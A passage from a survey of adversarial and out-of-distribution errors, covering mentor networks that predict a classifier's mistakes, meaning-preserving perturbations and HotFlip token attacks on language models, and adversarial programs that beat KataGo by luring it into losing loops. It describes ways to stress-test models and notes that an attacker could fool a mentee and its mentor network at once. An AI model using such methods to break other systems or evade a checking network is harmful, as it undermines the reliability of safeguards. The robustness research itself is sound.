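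Other detectors, such as Stoica and colleagues', check whether the network's answer stays consistent when the picture changes slightly. This approach suits both kinds of error, since an unfamiliar or attacked input may get a confident but unstable answer. Researchers have tested such detectors against attackers who adapt to them, with mixed results. The stability score described earlier became far worse than guessing, while Stoica and colleagues' method lost less performance under an adaptive attack than under their standard one.

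Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, directly tested whether learning to predict one kind of error carries over to others. They trained "mentor" networks to predict whether another network, the "mentee", would classify a picture correctly, and to imitate the mentee's class scores. Each mentor trained on the mentee's results for only one type of picture: ordinary test pictures, mildly damaged ones, or ones altered by an attack that typically changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. They then tested each mentor on all three.

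On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mentors, which are models trained to predict the mistakes of another model (the mentee), did best on average when they had trained on adversarially perturbed images. This is the clearest case of training on adversarial errors helping with out-of-distribution errors. Small perturbations were more useful for training than large ones, perhaps because they push images just across the decision boundary and so may teach the mentor where it runs. A mentor trained on one mentee's mistakes could also predict another's.

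Part of the advantage of training on adversarial errors may come from having more examples. One CIFAR-10 mentee classified 96.98% of ordinary test pictures correctly, leaving 302 errors among 10,000 pictures. About 210 of those errors would fall in the 70% set aside for training, whereas an attack can produce thousands. The shifted pictures were limited to mild noise, blur, spatter and changes of colour saturation, so the experiment did not test unseen classes, where the mentee is always wrong.

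The attacks in these comparisons targeted only the mentee. The mentor is also a neural network, so an attacker with access to both could search for a change to the input that makes the mentee err while the mentor predicts that the mentee's answer is correct.

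## The distinction in language models and in Go programs

Changing every pixel value of a photograph by 1/255 leaves a picture of the same thing, but no distance on text guarantees that a small change preserves the meaning. Replacing "15" with "16" in an arithmetic problem changes one character and the correct answer, while rewording the whole problem can change almost every character without changing the answer. A limit ε on the number of changed characters would therefore allow the first edit and forbid the second.

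Researchers therefore replace the budget with a list of edits that should preserve the meaning. *perturber* (2026), a software service, can change the vocabulary, simplify the language, reorder clauses, translate the text into another language and back, or add double negatives or typos. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) also uses look-alike characters, homophones ("bee" for "be"), swapped words ("older 6 times" for "6 times older") and added information that is plausible but irrelevant.

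### Correct answers that change

The starting point is a question that the model answers correctly. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) takes 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems in words, and makes one variant of each. In 341 variants the characters have new, randomly chosen names. In the other 336 the numbers have a different format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A pair counts as a *flip* if the model gets the original $q$ right and the variant $q'$ wrong, where $a^*$ is the correct answer to both:

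$$f(q) = a^* \quad \text{and} \quad f(q') \neq a^*$$

This is the corrupted-instance definition with initial correctness. The error-region definition leads to the same classification if the edit preserves the answer. The study discarded any pair in which the edit introduced an ambiguity. The prediction-change definition fits less well because a language model can word the same answer in many ways.

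The distinction between natural and robust error also applies here. A list of permitted variants replaces the ball of radius ε, and boundary error becomes the share of questions that the model answers correctly but gets wrong in at least one permitted variant. But testing one random variant per question doesn't measure that share. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 problems correctly, each problem has 20 permitted variants, and for 18 of the 90 exactly one variant produces a wrong answer. Testing one random variant of each of the 90 problems would find about one of these 18 errors on average. Testing every variant would find all 18, which together with the 10 problems the model originally got wrong gives a robust error of 28%.

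Because *Fragile Reasoning* picked its new names at random, its flips are closer to errors on randomly corrupted images than to adversarial errors. Some flips may not depend on the edit. If a model samples its answers and gets a problem right 90% of the time, asking it the same question twice gives a right answer followed by a wrong one 9% of the time.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) isolates the effect of the search by comparing an attack called HotFlip with random replacement in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose replacements for *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. The random version replaces tokens in the same positions, so any extra harm from HotFlip comes from its choice of replacements. However, neither method has to preserve the text's meaning, so a changed answer may not be wrong, and the comparison is a better test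 of the search than of wrong answers.

Tiny edits can change a language model's answer. In one example from *perturber*, extra spaces raised a question's length from 7 tokens to 9 and changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In another, the answer changed after the tool replaced words with easily confused ones, although the length stayed at 20 tokens. These selected examples show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Adding irrelevant sentences is a larger edit. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which unrelated sentences sharply raised error rates, especially on maths problems, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant material reduced this effect.

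All of these results depend on truth proximity, the assumption that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. *perturber* checked its examples with a separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which rated every pair as equivalent in meaning. This check is reasonable, but such a judge can miss the same subtle differences as the model under test. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), which studies systems that look up documents before they answer, deliberately breaks the assumption with some rewordings that make a question ambiguous. A system that then gives a different answer may have answered a different question.

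### Text the model has not seen

A model trained on web pages has probably seen many typos, so a misspelled question may well be in distribution for it, even if the question looks unusual. To check, a researcher would need the training data, which many developers do not disclose. Even with the data, it is hard to decide whether a few trillion words contain anything "like" a given question. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true out-of-distribution datasets are hard to define for language models with such broad training.

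One solution is to train a small model on text with known contents. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typos, so a misspelling such as "hte" is out of distribution for the model. The model reads one character at a time so that a typo doesn't also change how the text splits into tokens. To control the size of the shift, the researchers choose what share of the words in each test story to misspell, and put a single typo in each of those words.

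Another small model shows that unfamiliar problems differ in difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a GPT-2 network on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt gives some inputs between 0 and 1 with the values of a hidden function, and the network has to predict the function's value at another input. The functions are built from cosine waves:

$$\psi_k(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cos(k \pi x)$$

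When the training functions were all multiples of $\psi_1$, the error rose as the test functions included more of $\psi_2$ and $\psi_3$. With a different set of training functions, the error was negligible everywhere, even for test functions that had zero probability density in training. The paper's hypothesis is that those test functions lay in the *span* of the training functions, meaning they were sums of multiples of the training functions. For example, a network trained on multiples of $\psi_1$ and multiples of $\psi_2$, but never on a mixture, might still handle $\psi_1 + \psi_2$. Zero density is one formal definition of an out-of-distribution input, but here it would not predict which inputs cause errors.

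For large models, researchers rely on indirect evidence. A common measure is *perplexity*, which describes how improbable a model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, typos raised the perplexity of questions, while rewordings by a language model lowered it below that of the originals. The study concluded that unnatural wording did not explain the loss of performance. This is evidence against treating all failures on edited text as out-of-distribution errors. It is not conclusive, because text with low perplexity can still be out of distribution. Similarly, a model of CIFAR-10 gave high density to pictures of house numbers, which are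 not from CIFAR-10.

A second indirect method is to measure overlap with the training data of open models. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, includes pictures with objects that are not the main subject or that appear in odd combinations. It estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have a training overlap of no more than 5% with such pictures, and uses this as a premise for treating them as out of distribution for closed models too. The inference is plausible if closed developers collect data in similar ways, but they may not, and the pictures come from COCO, a dataset anyone can download.

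The division into covariate and semantic shift also needs adjusting. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can produce any text, including "I don't know", so a question on an unfamiliar subject usually still has a correct response. Most unfamiliar questions therefore resemble covariate shift. Some researchers also apply the term "out of distribution" to failures of safety training, in which a model gives responses that its developers trained it not to give.

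Board games remove two of these difficulties, because the rules determine what counts as an error and researchers can know where the training games came from. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate sequences of game moves against three automated opponents. The first searches for errors by picking the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply illegally. The second searches for unfamiliar positions rather than errors, by picking the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The third moves at random.

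### Meaningless stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a network that estimates the probability of winning and suggests moves. KataGo improves on these estimates by searching possible continuations, and more *visits* per move mean a longer search. The network learned mainly from *self-play*, games in which KataGo plays against itself.

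In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of a small perturbation to Go. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that make no difference to the result. In one position, KataGo with 50 visits correctly played a move that kills a large white group. After they added two pointless stones elsewhere, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead and gave up far more territory.

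The number of added stones serves as the distance, with a budget of two. As with text, the distance alone guarantees nothing, since one well-placed stone can decide a game. Lan and colleagues therefore used an *examiner*, KataGo with 800 visits, to check each position. If $V$ is the examiner's estimate of the probability of winning, $v$ is the tested program's, $s$ is the original position and $s'$ the altered one, an attack on the estimate succeeds when

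$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1, \quad |v(s) - V(s)| \le 0.15, \quad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.5$$

These conditions correspond to truth proximity, initial correctness and an error at the altered position. Suppose the examiner gives 0.75 before the change and 0.78 after it, while the program gives 0.80 and then 0.20. The program's error grows from 0.05 to 0.58, so the attack succeeds. When two stones are added, each must also be meaningless on its own, so that people can check it.

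For attacks on the choice of move, a change in the program's move is not enough to define an error, because a position can have several good moves. Lan and colleagues instead required that the new move lower the examiner's estimate of winning by at least 0.5 and that the program's original move still be good. Because the examiner can also err on an altered position, they had it consider the best move from the original position too.

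The board is discrete, so the attack tries out stones instead of following a gradient. Running the examiner on every altered position would take too long. But the three conditions imply that the program's estimate for the altered position must differ from the examiner's estimate for the original position by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and checking this first eliminates more than 99% of the candidates.

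When KataGo did not search, two stones were enough to make it play a losing move in 92% of games, averaged over several collections. With 50 visits, the attack produced a badly wrong estimate in 11 of the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in the collection (58%) and a losing move in 13 (68%). The abstract gives the 58% as the figure for losing moves.

These figures are not comparable with robust error on images, because an attack on a game succeeds if it finds an error near any one of the game's roughly 300 positions. If such errors occurred independently, a 68% success rate would require an error near only about 0.4% of positions.

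Lan and colleagues showed 100 of the examples to three amateur players. The players quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after discussion. They could identify the resulting move as a mistake in every case where KataGo's network had played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it had used search.

The order of moves seems to be part of the cause. The network relies heavily on the most recent moves, and the added stones replace those moves. Averaging the network's suggestions over two orders of the same moves reduced the success rate of the two-stone attack on the network from 100% to 89%, and of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%.

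This also suggests that the altered positions are out of distribution even though they are so close to real ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that the altered move history implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular stone would have easier ways to win. Both objections limit what the attack means for real games, but not its value as a test of whether KataGo judges equivalent positions equally well.

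### An opponent that exploits KataGo

Wang and colleagues allowed their attacker only legal moves. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo:

1. The adversary's network starts with random weights and plays game after game against KataGo.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query that network but has no access to the weights.
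3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo or one with more visits.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by inducing it to pass too early. These wins depended on a computer scoring rule that counts all uncaptured stones as alive. Lan and colleagues dismissed the result because human players would have removed the dead stones before counting. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

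Training against the corrected program produced a different adversary, whose wins do not depend on the scoring rule. It gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. This table gives its results against KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
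| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, and its training took about 14% of the computation that KataGo's did. For most of a game that it loses to the adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

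KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the failure in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on defences. Closed loops are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to judge them. He added a likely mechanism in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it has two "eyes", enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can be wrong for a group that loops back on itself. The rule is a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues described.

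The definition of an adversarial example does not fit, because the attack does not start from a correctly judged position and has no perturbation budget. Boundary error and robust error are therefore undefined here too. The error-region definition still applies, since the rules of Go determine who captures the loop. The definition of an out-of-distribution error also applies, because games against the adversary are a different source of positions from self-play, and KataGo is confidently wrong on those positions. Since only the positions change and not the rules, this is a covariate shift, which an opponent caused by search.

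A person who knows the weakness can exploit it without further search. One of the paper's co-authors, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way. A person could not learn to make by eye the pixel changes found by following a gradient, but people can learn to cause this error, so it seems to occupy a broad and recognisable region of positions. The adversary's exact strategy is less general. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

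### Defences since 2022

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such loops to start 0.08% of self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when KataGo used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

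Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, to test whether local processing caused the trouble with large loops. They could not use an ε-ball to measure success, so they proposed other criteria. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute, and more search should help it overcome its weaknesses.

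Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences:

| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in self-play, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loops in self-play, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Loops in self-play, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Loop | 512 | 81% |
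| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary's win rate against the nine-round defence fell from 81% to 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The successful loops differed in size and in the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player. In his comment, Wu says that such situations vary in so many ways that any one adversary probably finds one or two flaws and misses many others.

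In the "gift" attack, which involves no loop, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters. Wu found that the network's output in these positions stays the same when the rule changes. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault, excessive invariance, in digit classifiers.

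Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers against the original adversary. They started games from 24 positions that already contained a loop and played each position 30 times. The adversary won 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. This shows that the mixed network judges those loops better, but the adversary had trained against KataGo and never adapted to the new network. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that adapting can make a large difference. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against their vision transformer with 512 visits, while the retrained one won 78% even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

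In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, because its developers keep adding examples by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since a large enough loop with the right surrounding stones can make the network fail again. KataGo's developers have also released transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says analyze positions better and misread complicated fights less often. Stronger average play is weak evidence that a network will resist a new adversary, because the KataGo network that lost in 2022 was already superhuman.
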